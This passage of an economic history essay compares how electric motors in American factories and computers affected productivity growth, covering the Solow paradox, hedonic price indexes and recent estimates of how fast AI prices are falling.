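This arrangement determined the building's layout. Machines stood in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order in which work passed between them. All the shafting turned from morning to night even when only a few machines were in use, and friction consumed between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory. Workers spent much of their time tightening belts and filling thousands of oilers.

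Devine traced how electricity replaced this system in three steps. At first, owners took out the steam engine and put a large motor in its place, leaving the shafts and belts as they were. In the mid-1890s a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way. The motor let the mill use water power from a dam upriver, but the weaving process stayed the same.

Group drive came next, with each of several motors turning a short shaft for one group of machines. An early example was General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned a total of about a mile of shafting. Managers could shut down one department while the others kept working. They could also put a workshop at an angle to the main building, as a Connecticut bicycle maker did in 1897 in a new factory with six wings. Driving the shafts in those wings by belt from a central shaft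 would have been very awkward.

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving was at most 0.75% of those costs. An owner with a steam engine in good condition had little reason to replace it to save fuel.

The final step was unit drive, with a motor on every machine. It usually cost more to install than group drive because it often required five to seven times as much total motor capacity. Each motor had to meet its machine's maximum demand, whereas a motor serving a group could be sized for average demand because the machines rarely all worked at full load together.

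Without overhead shafts and belts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved steadily through the building. They also had room for travelling cranes, skylights and better lamps, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer had to hold up heavy shafting. Workers could take portable electric tools to a large piece of metal instead of hauling it to the machine. A factory could add a wing without stopping production to rehang its shafts.

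Manufacturers who described their experience with electric drive at engineering meetings around 1900 often reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. These speakers were enthusiasts, and firms that had gained little had less reason to speak, so the average gain was probably smaller. But even a third of the reported gain would have been worth many times the saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

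A firm had to change its factory as well as its motors to get these benefits. Old multi-storey buildings had been designed around shafts, and owners would not write off buildings and engines that still worked. Machine tools also changed slowly because manufacturers built them to be driven by belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. The cheapest and simplest motors used alternating current and ran at nearly constant speed. They became practical for more jobs as factories bought specialised machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds.

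Cheap current from power companies made the change easier for new and small firms, which often could not afford their own generators. Steam turbines had made large-scale generation cheaper, and by about 1914 power companies had more generating capacity than all other industrial establishments combined. Some also supplied expertise. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and provided the engineering and installation for free.

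### The productivity surge

Devine set these changes beside John Kendrick's estimates of output and productivity in American manufacturing:

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by 1.3% a year in the table's first decade, 1.1% in the second and 5.6% in the third. In the 1920s factories raised output by 64% while total hours fell by 5% and the capital stock rose by only 8%, so almost all of the output growth came from total factor productivity (TFP).

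The annual growth rate of total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points between 1909–19 and 1919–29. David found that the growth of factories' motor capacity could account statistically for roughly half of that increase. This is a correlation. Industries that bought many motors were often building new factories too, so some of the gain he attributed to motors may have come from the new buildings and the newer machines inside them.

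Still, his figure allows a rough estimate of the effect on the whole economy. Manufacturing produced about a quarter of national output, so half of a five-point rise in its productivity growth would have added about 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth nationally. The power companies' own efficiency gains would have directly added only 0.1 points, even if their TFP had grown by 5% a year, because their revenue share was just 2% at the end of the decade.

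Crafts reached a broadly similar result in his US growth accounts. He credited electricity with about 0.4 percentage points of annual labour productivity growth from 1899 to 1919, mainly from capital deepening, and about 1 point from 1919 to 1929, mostly from spillovers to the factories that used electricity. This peak contribution was more than twice what he found for steam in Britain, but the estimate depends heavily on how much of the manufacturing surge one credits to electric motors.

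Growth in electricity sales did not signal the surge in advance. Sales grew by between 11% and 14% a year in each period from 1902 to 1929, and grew fastest in the first period. They reached 1% of national product only after the surge had begun. British railways had reached 1% several years before their most productive decades began, so the two cases do not suggest a fixed interval between that point and the peak contribution.

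### Other causes of the 1920s surge

The timing suggests that electrification alone does not explain the productivity surge of the 1920s. Electric motors' share of factory drive rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points between 1919 and 1929, but productivity growth rose sharply only in the second decade.

The usual explanation is that how factories drove their machines mattered more than the source of power. Factories installed many motors before 1919, but mostly for group drive, and unit drive became common only in the 1920s. This is plausible, though nobody counted how many factories used each method. Devine inferred the dates from engineering debates, textbooks, the design of machine tools and the spread of power companies. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric said only that individual drives seemed to predominate in new equipment.

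Power capacity per unit of capital in manufacturing hardly changed between 1889 and 1909, fell slightly by 1919 and then rose by 36% over the next ten years. The rise is some indirect evidence that factories were switching to unit drive, which needs far more motor capacity for the same work.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argued that even this account is incomplete, and gave equal weight to the labour market. More than a million Europeans a year migrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this movement, and laws passed in the early 1920s ended migration on that scale. Industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective, and workers changed jobs less often.

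Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during the 1920s. It should have risen if high wages had simply led firms to substitute machines for workers. Industries with fast growth in output per worker also tended to have fast growth in output per unit of capital. David and Wright took this to mean that the new factories and the new employment practices reinforced each other. A tightly linked electric plant was vulnerable to mistakes, so experienced and reliable workers were worth more to its owner, and individual motors gave those workers more control over their machines.

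The breadth of the surge also suggests a common cause. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. Unrelated inventions would probably have helped some industries and left others behind. But breadth alone cannot distinguish the effect of electricity from that of wages or the strong investment of the 1920s, because all three affected nearly every industry at once. The correlation between electrification and capital productivity across industries is better evidence for electricity in particular.

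Henry Ford's moving assembly line may also help explain the productivity surge. Ford let other manufacturers study his methods, and they spread quickly after the war, as did automatic handling of materials and continuous chemical processes. David and Wright treated all three as part of electrification. Electric wires suited the assembly line better than shafts did, but Ford's Highland Park plant used group drive, which still relied on shafts, as well as individual motors. Treating mass production as the main invention and electricity as one of its tools could explain much of the same evidence.

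These disagreements affect how useful the case is as a guide to other technologies. The delay of about forty years came partly from problems that other technologies may share, such as the cost of replacing buildings that still worked. It also came partly from a war, immigration law and regulatory changes that let power companies build regional networks. David and Wright argued that a technology's effect usually depends on such coincidences of timing.

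The price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity also fell slowly, by about 2.5% a year between 1902 and 1912. A technology whose price falls faster could spread sooner. David used the case to argue that computers might also need decades to raise productivity, but he accepted that the comparison had limits, because information is a different kind of commodity from electric current and its output is harder to measure.

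## Computer sales before 1995 and the Solow productivity paradox

When David compared computers with electric motors in 1990, firms had been buying computers for almost forty years, yet American productivity was growing more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists called this the productivity paradox. Computer sales stayed small relative to the economy for much longer than the technology's fame suggested, which partly explains the paradox.

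### Revenue from 1951 to the early 1990s

The Census Bureau took delivery of the first UNIVAC, the first computer sold commercially in the United States, in 1951. IBM, which then made punched-card machines, soon overtook UNIVAC's maker, and by the mid-1960s it had supplied roughly 70% of the computers in use, by value. Its annual accounts are a convenient record of the early revenue ramp:

| Year | IBM revenue ($ billion) | Growth since previous row (% a year) | Revenue as a share of US GDP |
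|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 0.3 | – | 0.1% |
| 1960 | 1.8 | 20 | 0.3% |
| 1970 | 7.5 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 26.2 | 13 | 0.9% |
| 1990 | 69.0 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 1994 | 64.1 | −2 | 0.9% |

The last column is only a rough guide to the industry's size. Including IBM's foreign revenue, which was about half its total by the 1980s, makes the share too high, while leaving out its competitors makes it too low. IBM earned more from punched-card machines than from computers until about 1962.

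*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) reports that computer makers' sales averaged 1.1% of American non-farm business output in both 1974–90 and 1991–95, or about 0.8% of GDP. A reasonable guess is that computer revenue passed 0.1% of GDP around 1960 and, with software and services included, 1% around 1980. If so, computers would have taken about 30 years to reach 1%, compared with 14 for British railways and 39 for American electricity.

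Sales in dollars grew much more slowly than the amount of computing sold. *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy?* (1998), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, put the computer sector's growth at over 26% a year from 1982 to 1996, when the whole economy grew by less than 2.6% a year. The steep fall in computer prices accounts for much of the gap between the sector's 26% and IBM's 10%.

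### What customers bought and what observers expected

Early business customers mostly wanted computers for clerical work they were already doing. General Electric bought a UNIVAC in 1954 and used it for a factory payroll, and insurers and banks soon put their accounts on computers. By 1964 American Airlines was running its reservations on an IBM system. Personal computers brought word processing and spreadsheets to ordinary offices in the 1980s. Still, only about a quarter of American workers used a computer in mid-1987, according to The New York Review of Books.

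These purchases help explain why early sales did not lead to a surge in productivity. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, pointed out that computers first displaced older calculating equipment, such as punched-card sorters and desk calculators. Some early programs for statistical regression even used short cuts designed for mechanical calculators, and the results could be wrong in the first or second significant digit. Firms also computerised their most valuable tasks first. As computer prices fell, they added tasks that were worth less, so a firm with ten times the computing power did not get ten times the benefit.

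Many observers expected computers and automation to change the economy far more than they did. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted that automatic machinery would take ten to twenty years to become established and would cause worse unemployment than that of the 1930s. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. In the 1980s, the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin projected that automation would let the American economy of 2000 produce its output with over 20 million fewer workers.

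### Solow's remark and the slowdown after 1973

Robert Solow made his famous remark in a July 1987 *New York Times* review of *Manufacturing Matters*, by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman argued that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage of it. They added that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, because the result would depend on how well firms used the technology.

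In *We'd Better Watch Out*, Solow (1987) wrote that everyone felt they had lived through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan. He added, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He made the remark in passing while criticizing one book's argument, and he did not estimate how much computers should have added to productivity.

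The slowdown was large. In the figures Triplett used, labour productivity in the United States grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1% a year afterwards. TFP growth fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power* (Baily and Gordon, 1988) also found that annual growth in both measures was more than 1.5 percentage points lower in 1973–87 than in 1948–73.

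Discussions of the paradox often confused the question of why computers had not done more for productivity with the question of why productivity growth had slowed. The economist Zvi Griliches thought the slowdown was a real problem, but not one to do with computers. The two questions are separate because a technology can add to growth while total growth falls for other reasons.

### Computers as a share of the capital stock

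Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, offered the simplest answer, which was that businesses did not own enough computing equipment for it to matter much. Triplett reproduced their main estimates. The shares in this table are for 1993, and the contributions are to the growth of total output, which averaged 3.4% a year in the 1970s and 2.3% in 1980–92:

| | Share of capital stock (%) | Share of income (%) | Contribution, 1970–79 (points a year) | Contribution, 1980–92 (points a year) |
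|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| All information-processing equipment | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Computers, software and the staff who work with them | – | 2.7 | – | 0.40 (1987–93) |

If computers had an income share of 0.9%, their contribution of 0.21 points implies that the stock of computers grew by about 23% a year. That is very fast, but the stock would have had to grow by about 167% a year to offset a slowdown of 1.5 points at the same income share.

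Sales made computers look more important than their share of the capital stock did. In 1997 they accounted for about 14% of business spending on equipment, according to Triplett, but a far smaller share of the stock. Firms scrapped computers after a few years, so many purchases only replaced old machines. Power stations and railway lines last for decades, so most spending on new ones adds to the stock.

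The estimates assume that computers earned the same net return as other capital, but several economists thought they earned more. When Oliner and Sichel assumed higher returns, they got contributions of 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points, which are still small compared with the slowdown. In 2000 they wrote that the apparent puzzle had only reflected unrealistic expectations.

Their argument is convincing about the direct effect of owning computers. It does not cover any efficiency gains at firms that used them, which would count as TFP growth. Triplett thought Solow must have had TFP in mind, in which case the small capital share explains only part of the paradox.

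### Output that the statistics miss

Griliches instead explained the paradox as a measurement problem. More than 70% of private computer investment went to trade, finance, insurance, property and other services, where statisticians have trouble measuring output. If a bank or a consultancy uses computers to improve its service and the improvement isn't measured, the statistics include the cost of the computers but not the benefit.

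Cash machines show how this can happen. Each transaction cost a bank about half as much as one with a human teller, but customers made about twice as many transactions to withdraw the same amount, so the bank saved almost nothing. The main benefit was convenience, which did not appear in banks' measured output because they typically did not charge for it.

But better measurement does not always raise productivity figures. One study of American banks used a more sensible measure of output and found that their TFP had fallen while the official measure of their labour productivity rose sharply. The economist Kevin Stiroh compared 35 industries and found that TFP growth fell as computer use rose in the industries that used computers most. These included makers of stone, clay and glass products, whose output is much easier to count than a bank's.

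Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Statisticians measured services badly before 1973 too, so errors could have caused the slowdown only if they grew or if services became a much larger share of the economy. Triplett found little evidence that the errors had grown, and services had not expanded nearly enough. Either change would also have been gradual, whereas the slowdown was abrupt. He concluded that mismeasurement probably hid some of what computers contributed but could not explain the paradox.

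### Gains taken from rivals, and slow reorganisation

Studies of individual firms showed larger gains from computers than national statistics did. *Computers and Economic Growth* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1994) examined 367 large firms from 1988 to 1992 and linked computers to about one percentage point of annual output growth, several times what Oliner and Sichel estimated for the whole economy.

These results could be reconciled if some firms gained at others' expense. An investor who gets information a minute before everyone else can profit from it, but the seller loses the same amount. Timothy Bresnahan, Paul Milgrom and Jonathan Paul studied the stock market and concluded that better information there affected who received the gains without making them larger. Such transfers surely happened to some extent, but nobody has measured them across the economy. Large firms also used computers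 more heavily than the average business, which could explain some of the difference without any transfer.

Waste may also explain part of the paradox. Triplett cited a 1998 newspaper report that firms abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion. Replacing software and retraining staff also took time that firms rarely recorded as a cost. But firms kept buying computers, so waste can explain much of the paradox only if managers made the same mistake for decades.

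David attributed the paradox to the time firms needed to reorganise, as factory owners had needed time to adapt to electric motors. Triplett doubted the comparison because computing power had become more than two thousand times cheaper in about 45 years, and electricity prices had never fallen nearly as fast. Old water-powered mills survived for decades after electricity arrived, but mechanical calculators soon disappeared.

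This is a good objection to the idea that adoption was slow, but a firm can replace its calculators quickly and still take years to change how its departments work together. Later evidence supports David on this. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, used data on about 600 large firms from 1987 to 1994. The measured return to computers was two to five times as large when they compared changes over seven years rather than one. One would expect this pattern if firms needed complementary investment, such as training and new procedures, before computers paid off. It may also partly reflect errors in the data, which distort short-term comparisons more than long-term ones.

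### What later accounts found for 1974 to 1990

Growth accounts with better data and a wider definition of information technology made its early contribution look much larger. Crafts derived these figures for American business outside farming from Oliner and Sichel (2002), in *Information Technology and Productivity*:

| Source of labour productivity growth, 1974–90 | Points a year |
|---|---|
| More information technology capital per hour worked | 0.41 |
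| More of all other capital per hour worked | 0.36 |
| TFP growth in making information technology | 0.27 |
| All other TFP growth, including better-qualified labour | 0.32 |
| Total | 1.36 |

Information technology contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, half the total, in a period that includes Solow's remark. Growth in the stock of IT capital per hour worked contributed 0.41 points. IT capital had an income share of 3.3%, which implies that the stock per hour grew by about 12% a year. TFP growth in the IT industry contributed the other 0.27 points. The industry's sales were about 1.4% of business output, which implies TFP growth of roughly 19% a year, compared with 3.5% for British railways in their best period.

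The total is much higher than the 0.21 points that Oliner and Sichel found in 1994, partly because their figure covered only the use of computer hardware. The later accounts also include software, communication equipment, and efficiency gains in the factories that made the equipment. Crafts's 2001 paper includes those efficiency gains but not software or communication equipment, and gives 0.46 points for 1974–90.

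The estimate varies considerably with revisions and definitions. Crafts's 2001 version put the full contribution at 0.69 points, measured against output growth instead of labour productivity, and his 2002 version put it at 0.61. Dale Jorgenson and Stiroh found that information technology capital contributed only 0.32 points in 1973–90, mainly because they used a broader measure of national income, which made that capital's share of income smaller.

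Crafts compared the result with earlier technologies. Steam contributed at most 0.38 points a year in Britain, and electricity averaged 0.56 points in the United States from 1899 to 1929. The comparison slightly overstates the relative contribution of computers, because statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimated that this adjustment added nearly 0.2 points. Without it, information technology would still have contributed much more than steam and about as much as electricity.

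He concluded that the real paradox was why economists had expected so much so soon from a kind of capital that was still a small part of the economy. The one disappointment he acknowledged was that nobody had found spillovers from computers before the mid-1990s comparable to those from electricity in the 1920s.

Triplett suggested that expectations had run so high because people who felt they were living through a revolution were counting new products, whereas productivity growth depends on how fast new products appear relative to the number that already exist. The average American grocery shop stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. It added more products after 1972 than in the earlier period, but the annual growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%.

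The accounts also make the slowdown harder to explain. If information technology supplied half of the 1.36 points, everything else supplied only about 0.7 points a year. Growth from other sources had fallen by much more than the contribution from computers had risen.

### What revenue showed in 1970 and in 1987

An observer in 1970 could have seen that IBM's revenue had grown by 15% a year for a decade and equaled 0.7% of American GDP, and correctly concluded that computers were still too small a part of the economy to affect productivity noticeably. Later estimates put the contribution of computer hardware to productivity growth at less than 0.1 percentage points a year from 1959 to 1973. Projecting IBM's growth forward would have been less reliable. If its revenue had kept outpacing GDP as it did in the 1960s, it would have reached 1.5% of GDP in 1980 and about 3% in 1990, but it reached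 only 0.9% and 1.2%. Even a perfect sales forecast would not have shown that productivity growth was about to fall.

By 1987 revenue was a more misleading guide to information technology's effect on growth, which had not yet peaked. IBM took in about $54 billion that year, or 1.1% of GDP, and since 1984 its sales had grown only about as fast as the economy, as one would expect in a mature industry. But information technology's contribution to growth rose to 0.87 percentage points a year in 1991–95, and the larger productivity revival began only after that.

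Sales figures didn't show how quickly the industry was becoming more efficient. An observer who knew its sales were 1.4% of business output and guessed its TFP was growing by 10% a year would have estimated a direct contribution of 0.14 percentage points, about half the true figure. Better evidence was already available in 1987, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis had introduced quality-adjusted computer prices two years earlier.

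## Why computer sales understated how fast computing spread

Computer makers' sales averaged 1.1% of American business output in both 1974–90 and 1991–95, even though their customers got far more computing for their money each year. Revenue reflected little of the growth in computing because the price was falling almost as fast as the quantity was growing.

If customers spend $100 million a year on computing while the price of a unit of computing falls by 20% a year, the amount they buy grows by 25% a year, because the same money buys 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much as the year before. After ten years, they buy 9.3 times as much computing as at the start (1.25 to the tenth power), but annual sales are still $100 million.

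### When lower prices raise revenue

Whether revenue rises or falls as prices drop depends on the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, a price cut brings in just enough extra purchases to leave revenue unchanged. This table shows what a price fall of 20% a year would do over ten years at different elasticities:

| Price elasticity | Computing bought after ten years | Revenue after ten years |
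|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 times as much | one-third as much |
| 1 | 9.3 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 28 times as much | 3.1 times as much |

The economist John Quiggin thinks the elasticity for computing has long been close to 1, because information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant for decades (*The singularity and the knife-edge*, 2026). A constant share fits the data from 1974 to 1995 but not the earlier years, when IBM's revenue rose from 0.1% to 0.9% of GDP. New uses and rising incomes also increase demand at any given price, so revenue share alone is not enough to determine the elasticity.

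IBM's revenue fell by 7% between 1990 and 1994. If all of that revenue had come from computers, and their quality-adjusted price had fallen by 20% a year, IBM's customers would have bought 2.3 times as much computing in 1994 as in 1990.

### How a hedonic price index works

Statisticians usually measure inflation by following the price of the same product from month to month. This matched-model method works badly for computers, because most of the improvement comes when a new model replaces an old one. If the new model costs the same as the old one but runs twice as fast, the index may show no price change.

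A hedonic index instead estimates what buyers pay for each feature. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, traced the economic study of computers to Gregory Chow, who priced the machines of 1955–65 by their multiplication time, memory size and memory access time. A simple version with two features has three steps:

1. Collect the price, speed and memory of the new models on sale each year.
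2. Run a regression, which finds the equation that best predicts price from speed and memory, with a separate price level for each year. In an invented case, doubling a computer's speed adds 41% to its price and doubling its memory adds 23%.
3. Pick one fixed combination of speed and memory, and use the equation to work out its price in every year.

Suppose the typical new computer costs $2,000 in both of two years, but the second year's model has twice the speed and twice the memory. In the first year, a machine that good would have cost $2,000 × 1.41 × 1.23, or about $3,470, so its price has fallen by 42%. The price of a machine with the first year's typical speed and memory has fallen by the same proportion, to about $1,150.

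Statisticians then divide sales by the price index to get real output, which is output with price changes removed. If sales rise by 10%, real output rises by 10% when the index is flat, but by 29% when the index falls by 15% (1.10/0.85 ≈ 1.29).

Until December 1985, the Bureau of Economic Analysis assumed that computer prices did not change. It then adopted a hedonic index it had developed with IBM, and measured investment in computers began to grow much faster than spending on them.

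The change created a new problem, because the bureau valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Computing power that cost $1,000 in the base year still counted as $1,000 of output after its price dropped to $200. This exaggerated economic growth in the years after the base year, and in 1996 the bureau switched to a method that updates the prices every year.

### The gap between American and British indexes

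British statisticians kept to traditional methods for longer than American ones, so comparing the two countries' official price indexes gives a rough test of how much the method matters. In Crafts's comparison, which used figures from Nicholas Oulton, the American index for computers fell faster than the British one by 7.3 percentage points a year in 1979–89 and by 8.8 points in 1989–94. For software the gap was 0.6 points in the first period and 3.4 in the second.

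Buyers in the two countries chose from much the same machines, so most of the gap probably came from the method. Exchange rates and higher British inflation may explain some of it.

Crafts used this gap to estimate that quality adjustment supplied nearly 0.2 of the 0.68 percentage points a year he credited to information technology in 1974–90. About half of that contribution from quality adjustment came from capital deepening, and the rest from total factor productivity growth in making the equipment.

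### Nordhaus's long series

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, measured what computers could do instead of pricing their parts. Coyle and Hampton explain in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) that he rejected hedonic regression because it relies on a fixed list of features, while the features that matter keep changing.

He collected prices and performance for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern computers, and compared them with a person working by hand. His unit of computing power is roughly that of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He measured early machines by how long they took to add, and later ones by benchmarks, which are standard tests that time a computer on a set of harder tasks. To get a cost per computation, he spread each machine's price over its working life, assuming rates of interest and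 depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year.

Computing performance improved slowly at first. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as the same clerk without one. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the study, found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War, then growth in computing power of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The 2007 version found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since the days of hand calculation, depending on the measure.

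Nordhaus also found that the price of computing had fallen much faster than official statistics showed. Early studies estimated that computer prices fell 15% to 30% a year, and later studies estimated 25% to 45%. At the later rates, customers whose spending stayed flat would have bought 33% to 82% more computing each year.

His series covers hardware only. It leaves out the cost of software and network connections, and also what they added to a computer's usefulness.

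### Price falls that official indexes missed after 2000

Official American figures showed chip prices falling much more slowly after the early 2000s, which suggested that progress in computing had faded. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel studied microprocessors, the main chips in computers, and concluded that much of the apparent slowdown came from the official index. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which summarises their 2018 paper, the index tracked the prices of the same chip models over time, so it began to understate the decline when list prices stopped falling after a chip went on sale. A hedonic index, which used benchmark scores to adjust for performance, showed a faster decline.

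The problem went beyond microprocessors. Coyle and Hampton cite a 2022 review in which Byrne looked for research showing that official price indexes for electronic equipment could separate better quality from inflation. He found little or none for indexes covering about half of American investment in the equipment, 60% of its consumption and 80% of its production.

In a later paper, Byrne and colleagues measured chip output by counting transistors, the tiny switches that chips are made of. Their series shows a smaller boom in the 1990s and a smaller slowdown from the late 2000s than official figures do. Official indexes may therefore have exaggerated the contrast between the two periods.

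Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 and found that processor performance had improved about a hundredfold since 2000. The cost of computing kept falling rapidly until about 2015, then fell more slowly. Productivity growth had weakened in many countries a decade earlier, so they doubted that a lack of cheap computing was the cause.

### Countries that bought computers but did not make them

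When prices fall this fast, a country can gain a lot from computers without making any. Tamim Bayoumi and Markus Haacker tested this in *It's not what you make, it's how you use IT* (2002) by combining data on information technology spending in 41 countries with American hedonic prices adjusted for exchange rates. They found that most of the benefit went to users rather than producers.

Crafts reprinted their estimates for 1996–2000, including these:

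| | IT production (% of GDP) | IT spending (% of GDP) | Added to GDP growth by making IT (points a year) | Added to growth of real domestic demand by cheaper IT (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| United States | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Ireland | 14.2 | 1.4 | 2.10 | 0.20 |
| Malaysia | 31.5 | 1.4 | 3.31 | 0.21 |

Australia made almost no information technology but gained more from buying it than Malaysia did, even though Malaysia's production equalled almost a third of its GDP. Malaysia exported most of its output, so most of the benefit went to buyers abroad, as did much of the benefit from British cotton.

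Bayoumi and Haacker also estimated the social saving from information technology between 1985 and 2001. It was generally larger in richer countries, at 5.6% of GDP in the United States, 5.0% in Australia, 3.6% in Ireland and 1.1% in India.

These estimates depend on American hedonic indexes, so any error in those indexes affects the figures for every country. The method also infers the benefit from what people were willing to pay, without measuring whether they used the equipment well. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that a computer maker's revenue is a poor guide to which country benefits.

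### Do these indexes overstate the gain?

A hedonic index based on speed and memory counts some gains as improvements even though they don't benefit the user. Newer software often needs a faster machine to do the same job, which is known as bloat. A firm may also have to buy more speed than it wants because no one sells slow computers any more.

But this kind of index also misses improvements, such as lower weight or a better screen, unless the statistician adds them to the regression. Nordhaus measured performance directly and found that prices fell faster than the official figures showed. The net error could be in either direction, and it probably changed over time.

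A separate objection builds on Triplett's point that firms put cheaper computing to less valuable uses. In the constant-spending example, after ten years customers buy 8.3 more units for every unit they bought at the start. The extra computing would cost $830 million a year at the original price, but customers would not have paid that much for it. With an elasticity of 1, the most they would have paid for each extra unit adds up to only about $223 million.

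Growth accounting already allows for this because it uses each year's own income share, so it never values the new tasks at the old price. But it assumes that buyers correctly judged what the machines were worth to them, and the estimate would be too high if firms wasted their computers.

### Epoch AI's comparison of price falls

The price of artificial intelligence now seems to be falling faster than the price of computing ever did. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, reported estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, of how the lowest price of reaching a given score with an AI model changed over about three years. The estimates used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess.

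The cost of achieving a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. They fell fastest when a level of performance was new, at 66% a quarter, and half as fast two years later.

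Roodman and Bye compared this with four older technologies. Their multiples appear to compare logarithmic rates of decline, which would imply these yearly price falls:

| | AI's price fell faster by a factor of | Implied price fall (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | – | 92 |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 47 |
| Computing | 6 | 35 |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 13 |
| Electricity, century to 1973 | 54 | 5 |

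Comparing AI with electricity is a little unfair, because it sets a few early years of AI against a century that includes electricity's mature years. The gap between AI and computing is harder to dismiss, because computing also improved very quickly for decades.

Other methods show AI prices falling more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu built a hedonic index using benchmark scores in place of speed and memory, and found that the price per token, a short piece of text, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. A matched-model index fell by 7%.

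Much of the difference comes from what each method tracks. Epoch AI followed the cheapest model that could reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers cheap and expensive models together. Epoch AI also measured the cost of answering a question, which can fall when models need fewer tokens, even if the price per token stays the same.

These methods share two weaknesses. A benchmark's questions may have been in a model's training data, which would make the model look more capable than it is. AI companies may also sell below cost to win customers, so prices can fall without a matching gain in efficiency.

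If the 13-fold figure is right, firms selling a fixed level of performance have to sell 13 times as much each year as the year before to keep their revenue from falling. Many customers move to better models instead. The average list price per token of the models in Zhu's index rose by about 7% a year, because the new models were more capable but not cheaper.

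## The productivity revival of 1995 to 2005 in industries that made and used computers

American productivity growth finally picked up about eight years after Solow's remark. Output per hour in business outside farming grew by 1.5% a year in 1991–95 and by 2.4% a year in 1996–2001. Oliner and Sichel divided the growth in each period by source:

| Source of labour productivity growth (points a year) | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 | Change |
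|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology capital per hour worked | 0.46 | 1.02 | +0.56 |
| More of all other capital per hour worked | 0.06 | 0.17 | +0.11 |
| Better-qualified labour | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| TFP growth in making information technology | 0.41 | 0.77 | +0.36 |
| All other TFP growth | 0.17 | 0.23 | +0.06 |
| Total | 1.54 | 2.43 | +0.89 |

Information technology contributed 1.79 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1996–2001, almost three-quarters of the total. Its contribution had risen by 0.92 points, slightly more than productivity growth as a whole had risen. The contribution peaked in this period, 45 to 50 years after the first commercial sale of a computer. By Crafts's estimates, the peak was nearly twice electricity's in the United States and almost five times steam's in Britain.

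Computer hardware accounted for 0.35 of the 0.56 percentage points that came from extra technology capital. Hardware's share of income rose only from 1.3% to 1.7%. Dividing hardware's contribution in each period by its income share implies that the stock of hardware per hour worked grew by about 14% a year in the first period and 32% in the second.

### Small chip sales and large efficiency gains

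Crafts gave the technology industry's revenue share in 1996–2001 as 2.5% of business output, but that figure seems to cover little more than chips and computer hardware. Oliner and Sichel's own data put the sales of all four branches at 6.8%:

| Branch, 1996–2001 | Sales (% of business output) | Contribution of its TFP (points a year) | Implied TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 0.9 | 0.42 | 46 |
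| Computer hardware, apart from its chips | 1.3 | 0.19 | 14 |
| Software | 2.7 | 0.11 | 4 |
| Communication equipment | 1.8 | 0.05 | 3 |
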